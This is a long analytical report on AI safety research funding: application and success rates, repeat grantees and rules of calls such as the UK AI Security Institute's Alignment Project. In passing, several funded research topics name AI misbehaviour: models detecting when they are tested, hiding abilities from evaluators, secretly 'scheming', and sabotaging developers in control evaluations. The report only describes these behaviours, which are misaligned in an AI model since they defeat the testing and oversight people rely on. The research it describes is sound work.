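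Because the report reviews existing evidence, a "yes" for contributing to it shows a continuing connection to AI safety but not how much of a person's own research is about it. Russell was already working with FLI on public appeals in 2015, and it seems very unlikely that he would have dropped the subject without a grant. Conitzer and Dietterich seem closer to what optimists have in mind, since both were established AI researchers at universities in 2015 and were still involved 11 years later. But they presumably applied because the subject already interested them, and that interest might have lasted without FLI's money.

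Ermon's two grants suggest that a researcher's first grant can be a poor guide to their later work. His 2015 project aimed to make automated reasoning under uncertainty more dependable, and FLI lists four papers in this area, on topics such as sampling and counting the solutions to logical formulas. Someone worried about relabeling might have questioned their relevance to AI safety. Three years later he won $100,000 for "Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a project on methods for inferring what people or machines value from their behavior. Judging by the titles alone, he had moved closer to alignment than the early papers would have suggested, though by then FLI was offering money for work on exactly such questions.

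## Who applied to recent calls and who was funded

Several calls since 2023 have had far more money to give than FLI's did in 2015, but outsiders still learn little about who applies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been the most open about numbers, with figures for every stage of two calls, the Alignment Project and the earlier Systemic Safety Grants. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports the results of the Systemic Safety Grants.

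Other funders mostly publish their awards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names recipients of grants from the AI Safety Fund, which issued several calls on subjects such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and each other, lists recent grants with their amounts.

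| Call or programme | Applications | Shortlisted | Awards | Detail on who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | List of awardees; some fields named, without counts |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Over 300 | 82 | 20 | Leads, organizations and project titles |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical safety call | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| AI Safety Fund | Not found | Not found | 11 | Grantees and project titles |
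| Cooperative AI Foundation, grants to July 2025 | Not found | Not found | 9, of which it had described 5 | Leads or institutions, amounts and summaries |

UK AISI didn't say in its announcements of the two British calls how many applicants or winners had worked on AI safety before. Some of the missing figures may have been published in less prominent places.

### From 800 applications to 60 awards

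UK AISI shortlisted at most 12.6% of applications to the Alignment Project and funded 59% of the shortlist, so at most 7.5% of applications, or about one in 13, won an award. (The percentages of applications are upper limits because UK AISI gives the total only as "800+".) The Systemic Safety Grants shortlisted up to 27% of applications but funded only 24% of the shortlist, for an overall success rate of at most 6.7%. Both calls had lower success rates than FLI's, which funded about one applicant in eight.

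The Alignment Project rejected seven out of every eight applications on the expression of interest alone. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* scheduled the results of this stage for 17 September 2025, one week after the deadline. To read 800 applications in five working days, staff would have to read 160 a day, though they could have started before the deadline, and the timetable may have slipped.

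Evaluators working at that speed have to rely on what they can read quickly, such as the list of a team's five most relevant research outputs. This probably helps people with a strong record, whether in AI safety or another field. For example, a well-known economist's list would impress an evaluator who accepts that work on incentives is relevant.

UK AISI also reported that the applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. These figures describe where applicants work, so they don't show how many were new to AI safety. For example, a university might have both a long-established safety group and a mathematician who first heard of alignment when the call came out, and it would count as one institution whichever of them applied.

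The spread of applicants across 466 institutions makes it likely that many were new to alignment, since few of those institutions can have had an established alignment researcher. It is much weaker evidence that many were new to AI safety broadly defined, because computer scientists at many universities already work on some part of it.

Some of the applications may have reused proposals that UK AISI had already rejected. UK AISI's clarification document includes a question about whether unsuccessful applicants to the Systemic Safety Grants or the Challenge Fund could use their previous application for the Alignment Project. At least 280 applications to the Systemic Safety Grants had failed, so there were many proposals to reuse. A reused proposal can still come from a newcomer, but adding up the applications to all three schemes could count the same project twice.

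Applications came from 42 countries. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the 60 funded projects came from 8. Chance could explain some of this drop, because countries that send few applications will often win nothing even if reviewers treat everyone alike. If each application had a 7.5% chance, a country that sent five would have about a one-in-three chance of winning at least one award (1 − 0.925⁵ ≈ 32%). Without the number of applications from each country, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to chance, the quality of proposals or reviewers preferring familiar places.

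### Seven of the winning projects

The most direct way to count newcomers would be to look up what the lead researcher on each of the 60 awards had published before July 2025. A much smaller check is possible with seven projects that UK AISI or the winners' own institutions described publicly. UK AISI featured three of them. The other four come from *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, an announcement by Stanford's department of management science and engineering; from the ELLIS Institute (2026), an AI research institute in Tübingen; and from the Toulouse School of Economics's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

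| Lead researchers | Field or department | Subject | Earlier AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | AI safety nonprofit | An AI system that is safe by design | Yes |
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) and colleagues | Economics | Incentives and information in controlling AI | Unclear |
| Alex Smolin (Toulouse), Piotr Dworczak (Northwestern) | Economics | Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Unclear |
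| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Physics | Making the results of training predictable | Unclear |
| Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | Management science and engineering | A mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous AI system | Unclear |
| John Duchi, with Ramesh Johari and Van Roy (Stanford) | Statistics and electrical engineering; management science and engineering | The data that AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Unclear |
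| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping (ELLIS Institute) | AI research institute | Whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them | Unclear |

"Unclear" means only that the announcement doesn't show whether the project's leader is new to AI safety. Some of these researchers may well have published on safety before, which their publication lists would show. Based on the announcements alone, between zero and six of the seven projects could be led by newcomers.

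The field test gives a firmer answer, though it depends on whether one judges by department or by research topic. Economists or physicists lead three of the projects. By department alone, Van Roy's and Duchi's projects also come from outside computer science, which makes five. But statisticians and electrical engineers do much of the world's machine learning research, so someone who judged by topic might well put Van Roy and Duchi with the mainstream academics.

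The seven are not a random sample either. UK AISI picked its three to illustrate the range of its portfolio, and that favors unusual combinations. The other four became known through university or institute announcements, and individual researchers and small safety nonprofits are less likely to have a press office. The sample may therefore exaggerate how many awards went to professors from other disciplines.

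Still, it contains examples of people from other fields winning grants, and in economics the topic list seems to have helped. The UK AI Security Institute had included a problem on mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people acting in their own interest produce a desired result. The institute suggested treating alignment as a game between an AI system and the human it works for. Bergemann and Morris won a grant for a project in this area, part of which concerns what they call memory design. Developers can build an AI system to remember some things and forget others, which may let them influence its behavior in ways that aren't possible with people. An economist has good professional reasons to be interested in this, whatever they think about the risks of advanced AI.

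The ELLIS project is closer to mainstream safety research. If a model can detect that it is being tested, good behavior in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy had already asked for research on models that hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. But this grant will pay for five people to work full time for two years, and some of them might be new to the subject even if the three principal investigators are not.

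Van Roy is named on two of the seven projects, so the 60 awards did not go to 60 separate teams. Stanford researchers lead three of the seven, so at most 58 of the 466 institutions that applied can have led a winning project.

### The second round that did not open

When UK AISI announced these awards in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer, and in March it still expected one. By 13 August, the website of *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, with no reason given.

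The website also changed how it described the money. In February, it listed £27 million as the total funding available for alignment research, but the August version lists "over £27 million" as the amount awarded to more than 60 projects in the first round. If the August wording is accurate, the first round used all the money the coalition had raised, and a second would have needed new money. Whoever updated the website may also have summarized loosely.

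The lack of a second round probably matters more to newcomers than to established groups. At least 740 applications failed, most of them without individual feedback. Someone who has just learned what alignment research is may need a second attempt to write a competitive proposal and may not know which other funders to approach, whereas a safety nonprofit that loses one grant generally knows several. A second round would also have shown, with little extra effort, how many first-time applicants were interested enough to reapply.

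### The Systemic Safety Grants

UK AISI's other call, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on protecting the institutions and infrastructure in which people use AI, such as hospitals, courts and financial markets. It awarded seed grants of up to £200,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's maximum. AISI named the leads, organizations and title of every project, so all 20 can be roughly classified. The groups below are based on the project titles, and another reader might place one or two projects differently.

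| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How organizations and industries can use AI safely | 10 | Learning from AI safety incidents (Nottingham) |
| How AI agents behave and make decisions | 5 | AI agents in competitive and cooperative games (Edinburgh) |
| Privacy and security | 3 | Models that can work out where a photograph was taken (Southampton and others) |
| Disinformation and the reliability of information | 2 | False information during security incidents (Alan Turing Institute) |

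A university is listed first for 17 of the 20 projects. The organizations listed first for the other three are the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; Newtons Tree, whose project is about using language models in hospitals and clinics; and the research center of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. No dedicated AI safety organizations like LawZero appear at all.

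This counts against a simple version of the skeptical view, that calls fund the same few safety nonprofits. The topics probably explain much of it, since a group that studies deception in language models has little reason to propose a project on telecom networks or judicial decisions. The choice of reviewers may also have contributed. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the evaluation. More than 150 external reviewers drew up the shortlist, which an expert panel then assessed. Reviewers recruited that widely are less likely to know applicants through the AI safety community. But UK AISI made the final selection, and it has not published a list of rejected applicants.

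The 20 teams were not necessarily all new to AI safety. A university researcher may have published on the subject for years, and some of the projects, such as an Oxford one on AI agents that operate a computer, are on familiar AI safety topics. Staff at the Health and Safety Executive have long experience of preventing industrial accidents, so they are not new to safety in general, but they may never have published anything on AI safety.

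Counting individuals doesn't make this easier, because the 20 projects have 48 named leads between them, often from different fields. *AI and Hard Choices*, for example, brings together the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, both of Oxford.

All 20 funded projects include at least one British organization, although applications also came from abroad. Two of the projects have foreign partners, from Canada and Australia. The awards are therefore weak evidence of how newcomers outside Britain fared.

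### Other funders' awards

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on its 2025 technical safety call and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. How much it did spend, and on whom, is harder to establish. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a fellowship with the organization, puts 2025 grants by the funder's technical safety team at more than $150 million, but that total doesn't separate grants made through the call from the team's other grants.

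If the funder spent what it had planned on the call, the call accounted for at most about a quarter of the money. The rest would have gone through other routes, such as the direct approaches Mendel described. Even a complete list of the call's winners would therefore include only some of the people this funder brought into the field.

The growth in its spending is also suggestive. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The categories differ, and Transformer's is probably narrower, so the figures don't show that spending rose twelvefold in a year. But if it rose even half as fast as that, the number of experienced safety researchers can hardly have kept up. The funder must then have paid for new people, much larger grants to people it already knew, more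 computing, or some mixture of these, and the totals don't show which.

Individual grantees can be hard to classify as newcomers or established researchers. According to UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Edge*, Brad Knox, an academic funded by Coefficient Giving, works on designing reward functions, which tell a learning system what people want from it. His grant supports research on the beliefs, values and decisions of artificial agents, and through it he helps run a two-year initiative that brings university researchers together with the AI safety community. Knox's subject was already close to alignment, so he may not be a newcomer, but the initiative could introduce other academics to the field. The university doesn't say whether the grant came from the 2025 call or from a direct approach.

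The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to its 11 new grantees, an average of over $450,000. One grantee, Apollo Research, will build monitors to catch AI agents "scheming", or secretly working toward goals of their own. Another, the California Institute of Technology, will use AI to detect dangerous proteins designed to imitate others. Apollo was already in the field by any definition. The Caltech team may well come from biology, and it could count as new to AI safety even if it has years of experience in biosecurity. The fund had asked for proposals on both subjects, so both kinds of applicant were to be expected.

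Smaller programmes can fund an equally mixed group of recipients. The Cooperative AI Foundation had described five grants by July 2025. Two went to researchers at New York University and Harvard for work on AI agents and negotiation, one to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit already concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and two to peace researchers in Sweden.

One of the Swedish grants was the foundation's first on its "early-career" track. It went to Sophia Hatz, an associate professor of peace and conflict research at Uppsala University who leads a working group on the international governance of AI. She comes from an outside discipline, but she was evidently not new to research, and perhaps not new to AI risk. A funder's figures for "early-career" awards would therefore be a poor measure of how many newcomers it funds.

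The published descriptions of winners in two other large programmes cover their subjects in more detail than their careers. ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious and speculative research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the teams as experts in category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification and the integration of technology into society. Many of them could pass the field test, especially the mathematicians, but a list of specialties doesn't show whether they had already turned to AI safety before applying.

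The titles in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* are even harder to interpret. "Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games" is clearly meant as safety research. "Formal Verification of Software" could have been the title of a computer science project at any time in the past forty years, and "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents" could belong to safety or to ordinary product engineering. Any of the three proposals might have come from a researcher who had never used the word "safety" or from someone who had worked on AI safety for a decade.

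### Estimating newcomers' share of the awards

Since no funder here has published the share of newcomers among its winners, it is tempting to estimate it from the applicants. The formula from the invented call with 100 applicants can be rewritten with two unknowns: the newcomers' share of the pool, *p*, and how many times likelier an established researcher's application is to succeed than a newcomer's, *k*. Then

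newcomer share of awards = *p* ÷ (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to a call with 60 awards, like the Alignment Project. The shares and success rates are invented.

| Newcomers' share of applications | Newcomer awards if success rates are equal | If established researchers do twice as well | If they do five times as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 70% | 42 | 32 | 19 |
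| 90% | 54 | 49 | 39 |

The same 60 awards could include as few as 10 newcomers or as many as 54, and UK AISI has announced nothing that rules out either figure. The estimate is more robust when newcomers submit a larger share of the applications. If they submitted 90%, they would win at least half the awards unless established researchers had more than nine times their success rate. If they submitted 70%, established researchers would need only about 2.3 times their success rate to take half.

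A gap of that size is plausible. In the NSF figures for fiscal year 2000, previous grantees were about 1.7 times as successful as new investigators. Those figures cover other sciences and define newcomers by their grant history, so they are only a rough guide. Two-stage calls can also turn small advantages into large ones. If established researchers are 1.5 times as likely to be shortlisted, and 1.5 times as likely to win once shortlisted, they are 2.25 times as likely to win overall. Newcomers who submitted 70% of the applications would then receive about 51% of the awards. The help UK AISI gave to shortlisted applicants may have narrowed the gap at the second stage, but the great majority of applicants had already been rejected by then.

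The Alignment Project started with about £15 million and reached £27 million after new partners joined, including OpenAI with £5.6 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported OpenAI's statement that its contribution would only increase the number of vetted projects that could go ahead and would not influence how UK AISI chose them. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects at that average.

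The other 27 or so would then have been funded only because more money arrived later. If reviewers tended to rank established researchers first, newcomers would be more common among those 27 than among the first 33. In that case, the later money would have done more than the original budget to bring new people into the field.

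## Repeat grantees and the entry rules that favour or exclude newcomers

If established researchers win more than their share of awards, the same names should appear repeatedly in funders' records. Nobody seems to have published a count of repeat grantees in AI safety, either for one large funder or across several. But the records contain some information about earlier grants, and the rules of the calls help explain why past winners may find it easier to win again.

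### Repeat funding in the public records

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, often notes in its online grants database that a grant follows earlier support. For example, it gave about $1.04 million to ARENA, a programme that trains people in machine learning engineering for alignment work, and noted that this followed support in July 2024. Its $1.87 million grant to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, followed support in April 2023.

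Academics also receive follow-on grants. Open Philanthropy's *AI Standards Lab AI Standards and Risk Management Frameworks*, a page mainly about another grant, lists $1.1 million over two years for David Bau of Northeastern University. Bau works on interpreting large language models and had received support in November 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* lists a $2.5 million follow-on grant to GovAI, which researches AI governance.

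Other entries mention no earlier support. The AI Standards Lab received $200,000, and Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn Independent AI Alignment Research* records $19,231 for one person's technical work. Each of the four follow-on grants is at least five times as large as either of these. Six examples are too few to show whether that holds across the database, but a funder might reasonably start small and give more once it trusts a grantee. In that case, repeat grantees would receive a larger share of the money than of the awards.

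Searching the database for these notes is not enough to count repeat grantees accurately. Staff may not add a note every time, and the notes cover only this funder's own grants. A single entry can also combine two grants, like the $1.17 million for the Safe AI Forum or the $3.38 million for MATS, so the number of entries does not match the number of grants.

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a statistical analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the downloadable version of the database listed only three grants under the focus area for risks from advanced AI, which didn't match the website. A count of repeat grantees from that file would have missed nearly all of them. The analysis covers trends in grant sizes and yearly totals and doesn't identify repeat grantees.

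The Long-Term Future Fund, which is now closing, gave much smaller grants, often to individuals. EA Funds, which runs it, reports more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000. EA Funds also says the fund gave many people and organizations their first funding, but doesn't say how many.

With the number of different recipients, one could work out the share of repeat grants:

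repeat share of grants = 1 − (number of recipients ÷ number of grants)

If the 820 grants had gone to 600 recipients (an invented figure), 220 of the grants, or 27%, would have been repeat grants. This share wouldn't show how many recipients came back, because the repeat grants could have gone to 220 different recipients or all to one. The share also tends to rise as a fund gets older, because everyone is new to a fund in its first round. A fund that started in 2017 may therefore have a higher share than one that started last year, even if both are equally open to newcomers.

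The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, makes most of its grants to organizations. Counting its repeat grantees could show how often the same groups return, but it would be a poor guide to whether individual researchers are new to the field, since a group receiving its fifth grant may have hired half its researchers that year.

The five grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation had described by July 2025 went to five different institutions. But the list covers only recent grants, and any of the five institutions could have received earlier grants from the foundation or money from another funder.

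### Renewals and new awards

A repeat grant can be a renewal, which pays for more of the same work, or a new award to the same person for a different project. A newcomer brought in by a call will probably need a second grant to stay, so repeat grants are not necessarily signs of a closed field, though skeptics tend to treat them that way. A funder with no repeat grantees would either be losing everyone it recruited or relying on others to keep them.

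Bau's two grants could fit either view. If he was new to safety research in 2022, the second grant suggests that the first helped bring him into the field. If he was already established, both grants went to someone the field knew. The database note doesn't show which was the case.

Some repeat grants do not show that a funder favours established grantees. Open Philanthropy called its $1.87 million repeat grant to the Center for AI Safety an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations while ending its support. Repeat grants to ARENA and MATS pay for training people who are fairly new to the field. If Coefficient Giving doubled its support for these programmes, repeat grantees would get a larger share of its money, but more newcomers would also benefit.

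It can also be hard to tell whether a grant continues an old project or starts a new one. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute received 373,000 Swedish kronor from the Cooperative AI Foundation for a preliminary study of how interactions between AI agents might threaten international peace. The study was partly intended to help design a possible follow-up project on international governance. If the foundation funded that project too, people could reasonably disagree about whether the second grant was a renewal or a new award.

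A funder that pays for a single project in instalments can make the team look like repeat grantees. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), a joint call from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, funds research on large groups of interacting AI agents. It states that Schmidt Sciences pays for large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts, with later gifts depending on progress. A two-year project could therefore be recorded as two awards to the same team, although the team competed only once.

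A search for names that occur twice can overcount repeat grantees, because one person can win two awards in the same round. Ben Van Roy, for example, appears on two Alignment Project awards, according to Stanford MS&E, but he won both at the same time.

### Following people from one funder to another

No count of repeat grantees exists, so at present one can only trace a few names. Stefano Ermon and Owain Evans each won grants from the Future of Life Institute in both 2015 and 2018, though the title of Ermon's second project suggests a new subject rather than a renewal. Apollo Research won money from the AI Safety Fund, and Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving said his team's work included helping Apollo grow. Katja Grace's AI Impacts had two funders in 2015, but both were paying for the same year of work.

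These cases confirm that repeat funding happens, but they can't show how common it is, because people and groups with long histories are the easiest to trace.

Tracing also misses a lot, because funders don't publish every grant and groups change their names. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, was the Singularity Institute until 2013. Money can also pass through an intermediary. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, provided the $12 million that FAR.AI gives away, but the researchers who receive it are FAR.AI's grantees. If one of them later won a grant directly from Coefficient Giving, the funder's database might well show no earlier support. Similarly, *The Alignment Project* lists 16 partners, some of which may already have funded some of the project's winners separately.

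Students are probably the largest gap in award lists, because a grant to a professor often pays for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers whom the list doesn't name. When one of them later applies alone, they seem to have no funding history, even if safety grants have paid their salary for four years.

Almost all of these gaps make people look newer than they are, so a count based on public names would give a minimum for the number of repeat grantees. The true number could be much higher.

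### The Alignment Project's rules

Entry rules affect newcomers before anyone judges their ideas. UK AISI explained many of the Alignment Project's rules in a Q&A document, which it updated on 13 August 2025 after a webinar for applicants.

UK AISI was asked whether career changers without much research experience could apply. It replied that it would decide case by case, but that relevant expertise and "evidence of successfully delivering work in the field" were important, and that approval was less likely without such evidence.

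Who this rule puts at a disadvantage depends on what "the field" means. If it means AI alignment, the rule counts against almost every newcomer. If it means the applicant's own field, the rule mainly affects people with no research record anywhere, and a distinguished economist would not be at a disadvantage. The second meaning fits better with the application guidance, in which UK AISI welcomed people "just beginning to explore" its research areas. UK AISI also asked there for earlier work relevant to the proposed research, so an economist with a project on incentives could presumably list papers on incentives.

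The application form also let people list patents and products, not just papers, which helps engineers from industry. Applicants could include their collaborators' work too, so a newcomer could make up for a thin record by finding an experienced partner, if they knew one.

A proposal had to pass all five of UK AISI's criteria to be shortlisted, so a strong idea could not make up for a weak team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newcomers do as well as established researchers on four of the criteria but are half as likely to pass the fifth, the team's ability to deliver. They would then be half as likely to be shortlisted, and if they sent in 70% of the applications, they would get about 54% of the places on the shortlist.

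Who read the first applications also matters. Most applications failed at the expression-of-interest stage, where UK AISI's research sponsors reviewed quality under the published procedure, though they had no seat on the final panel. Experts in alignment may be good at spotting a useful idea that an outsider has described in unfamiliar terms, but they may also prefer approaches they already know. UK AISI has published nothing that shows which effect was stronger.

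#### Time and training

The Alignment Project did not pay for training, because UK AISI expected teams to have "existing capabilities and skills" for the work. A mathematician who needed a course in machine learning would have had to pay for it some other way or bring in a collaborator. The grant covered salaries, so people could probably do some learning on the job. But it covered only staff working directly on the project, and their hours needed an audit trail.

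Projects could also be short. UK AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. Six months is enough for a group that knows the literature and has its code running, but someone from another discipline could easily spend half that time catching up. However, one winning project, at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, runs for two years.

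UK AISI normally expected work to begin within about two weeks of signing the funding agreement. Webinar attendees pointed out that this left no time to hire. UK AISI answered that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable and that it would not reject a strong proposal just because the team still had to hire. New faculty members who were still hiring could ask for a later start.

In practice, the start date was a preference. But the guidance for applicants gave the two weeks without mentioning the exceptions, so anyone who didn't read the answers may have concluded that they couldn't apply. Established groups with researchers already on the payroll didn't need an exception.

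#### Who could lead a project

The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organization for the length of the grant. This stopped most PhD students from leading projects, although they could be collaborators. PhD students employed by their university, as is common in some European countries, could lead. UK AISI said that if a student led a shortlisted team, it would ask the team to put an employed member in charge rather than reject the proposal.

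This is a reasonable solution for the team, but it makes the award list harder to interpret. A student new to AI safety could come up with a project, write most of the proposal and do most of the research, and the list might still show only an established professor as leader.

OpenAI took the opposite approach with the graduate fellowships in its 2023 Superalignment programme. It wanted to "empower" students "directly", with $75,000 for living costs and $75,000 for computing and research. It hoped to pay the computing money straight to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. Fellows could also join a chat group and talk to OpenAI's researchers.

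Another Alignment Project rule probably affects junior researchers most. UK AISI makes its agreement with the university, so the agreement ends if the researcher moves to a different university during the project. A professor with a permanent post can plan around this more easily than a postdoctoral researcher whose contract is about to run out.

British subsidy law can count earlier grants against an applicant. An organization that sells goods or services may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over the previous three financial years. But the limit generally doesn't apply to universities and nonprofits, where most established safety researchers who apply for grants are likely to work, so it would do little to make room for newcomers.

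### Help for applicants, and when it arrives

UK AISI also did several things that should help newcomers. Researchers needed only a rough budget for the first form, and could submit it before their university had given all its approvals. AISI promised in *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* to cover 100% of eligible costs, so universities didn't have to put their own money into a subject they might know nothing about.

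The research sponsors were probably the most help to newcomers. They could narrow the question, comment on the methods, point out risks and check the budget. An experienced safety researcher may already have colleagues who do this, but for an economist with no contacts in alignment, a sponsor could be the first person in the field to discuss their work with them seriously.

However, only the 101 shortlisted proposals got this help. UK AISI offered much less before the first deadline, when newcomers were most likely to misjudge what it wanted. It held its webinar on 11 August and took questions only until 13 August, four weeks before applications closed. It published general answers instead of replying to individual emails, which was fair to everyone, but someone who first heard of the call in late August could only read the answers to other people's questions.

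People without an institution could also apply. The AI Security Institute opened the call to independent teams anywhere in the world and planned to match independent researchers with an organization that would receive and manage the grant. It said in one answer that this would "usually" happen and in another that it would decide case by case. It didn't explain how such a researcher would meet the requirement for an employment contract. Someone deciding whether to leave a job in industry therefore couldn't be sure of being matched or of meeting that requirement.

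Independent researchers can apply to the 2026 joint call on interacting AI agents, but the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners will finalize the funding only if the researcher joins an eligible nonprofit or finds a fiscal sponsor, an organization that manages the money on their behalf. People who already work in AI safety are more likely than newcomers to know an organization that will take them on or sponsor them.

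### Short forms, repeated deadlines and nominations

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was easier to enter. Its first stage asked for 300 words, a quarter of the 1,200 that UK AISI allowed for the main parts of its form. People still looking for a faculty job could also apply for start-up money without having an employer first, even if they might end up in industry.

The call set a higher bar for proposals to start a new research organization, or a new team at an existing one, and put them through more checks. It also set a high bar for some research topics, including "entirely new research agendas" for aligning AI far more capable than people, and advised undecided applicants to avoid those topics. The call was therefore most open to newcomers who wanted to work on problems the field already recognized.

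A short form saves newcomers time but gives them little room to explain an unfamiliar idea, so evaluators may rely more on reputation. For its *Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines asks for a one-page summary and the CVs of the lead researchers and expected contributors, and promises a review within a week of the deadline. Well-known applicants have an advantage when the application has one page of ideas and several of CVs.

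The joint call's organizers do not accept letters of support, which removes one advantage of being well connected. They also offer a tier of up to $300,000 for pilot studies and exploratory research, which may suit a team trying out a new subject. But they still judge the team's expertise, and junior faculty have to show that they can contribute successfully to the project.

Frequent deadlines help rejected applicants, who can soon try again. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* has a deadline every three months and accepts applications from individuals as well as organizations. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, is always open. It mainly supports early-stage work and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000. UK AISI told unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project that they could revise their proposals for future rounds, but it has not held one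 since.

FAR.AI's nomination rule is the most restrictive. It was still on the *Grantmaking* page in June 2026, and FAR.AI doesn't appear to have opened a public call by then. The wording doesn't make clear whether the researcher or the nominating expert needs the "strong track record".

Nomination doesn't necessarily favor people already in AI safety. An expert can suggest a computer scientist who has never seen an AI safety funding call and would not have applied to one. One of FAR.AI's four listed grants went to Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, for work that includes data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and model stealing. Both are also standard topics in computer security, so a nominator could easily find good candidates outside the safety community. Nomination excludes people whom no expert knows, whether they have worked on safety for years or have just become interested.

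### Special treatment for first-time applicants

None of these funders appears to reserve awards for newcomers or set a target for newcomers' success rate. The US National Institutes of Health comes closer by giving early-stage investigators a separate status.

It is hard to tell from success rates alone whether such a status changes who wins, because early-stage applicants differ from older ones in many other ways. The ten-year limit allows a better comparison. Researchers who finished their training nine and a half years ago should be much like those who finished ten and a half years ago, but only the first group has the status. If the first group won clearly more often, the status would be the most likely reason.

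Reserving awards for newcomers would help them only if the quota were higher than the number they would win anyway. Suppose a funder makes 60 awards, newcomers send in 70% of the applications, and established researchers are twice as likely to succeed. Newcomers would win about 32 awards without a quota, so reserving 20 for them would have no effect. If established researchers were five times as likely to succeed, newcomers would win about 19, and reserving 20 would add only one.

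## Whether existing projects are renamed to fit a call

A funder could know which of its grantees were new to AI safety and still not know whether their projects were new. A researcher who has never published on the subject can win a grant for work that was half finished when the call opened. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in the field, which would require comparing proposals with the work applicants were already doing. But researchers who study science funding have examined the problem in physics, nanotechnology and other fields, and their findings give some idea of what to expect.

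### One lab, three proposals

A hypothetical university lab has spent three years on software that flags medical scans unlike the ones it was trained on, so that a doctor can check them. When a call for AI safety research comes out, the lab could respond in three ways.

A lab that works with scans could relabel its current plan by submitting it under the title "Detecting unfamiliar inputs for safe AI". Only the title and the opening paragraph would mention safety, while the scans, experiments and planned papers would stay the same.

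Or the lab could apply its existing method to a problem it has never worked on. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works, and the lab's software might be able to flag lists that differ from those produced during normal behavior. The lab could test whether this catches an AI agent that is about to do something its operators have forbidden. That would take new data, new experiments and probably a collaborator who knows language models.

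Finally, the head of the lab could drop the detection software and start a new project. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the research areas in its technical safety call, asks for "control evaluations". In these, one team controls an AI that is secretly trying to sabotage its developers, and another team tries to get useful work out of the AI or at least catch the sabotage. The lab's experience with scans would be of little use. This would be the clearest case of redirection, and probably the hardest to get funded, because nothing in the lab's record shows that it can do the work.

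A rough way to tell these proposals apart is to cross out every sentence about AI safety and see what remains. The relabeled proposal is still a complete research plan. The proposal to monitor AI agents loses the reason for its choice of data, and the one on control evaluations loses nearly everything. Real proposals are often mixtures. A lab might spend half of a grant on scans and half on language models, so whether the proposal counts as relabeled depends on which half a reviewer looks at.

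### How wide a label can be

Existing projects are easiest to rename when a call is broad. When applicants to the Alignment Project asked UK AISI whether a topic was in scope, it usually said yes, with a condition. Work on vision models was eligible if applicants could show it was relevant to AI safety. Data privacy and software and hardware security were in scope if linked to "AI safety and security risks". UK AISI also welcomed non-technical proposals that fitted its priorities, and said it was open to innovative topics outside the listed areas.

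UK AISI didn't say in these answers how strong a proposal's link to AI safety had to be. A hardware security group could add a sentence pointing out that AI models run on the chips it studies, or it could design a whole project around the ways an AI system might exploit those chips. Reviewers therefore have to decide which links are strong enough.

UK AISI had good reason to make the call broad, because it wanted applicants who had never considered alignment, and such people come with their own research topics. A narrower call would have kept out some relabeled projects, but also some researchers who wanted to try a familiar method on a safety problem.

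UK AISI also encouraged unsuccessful applicants to the Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund to pursue their projects through the Alignment Project. Resubmission alone isn't relabeling. Both earlier schemes also funded AI safety and security, so a rejected project on monitoring AI agents, for example, could go into the new call with its purpose unchanged. A rejected project is also less likely to be under way, since the applicants were still looking for money.

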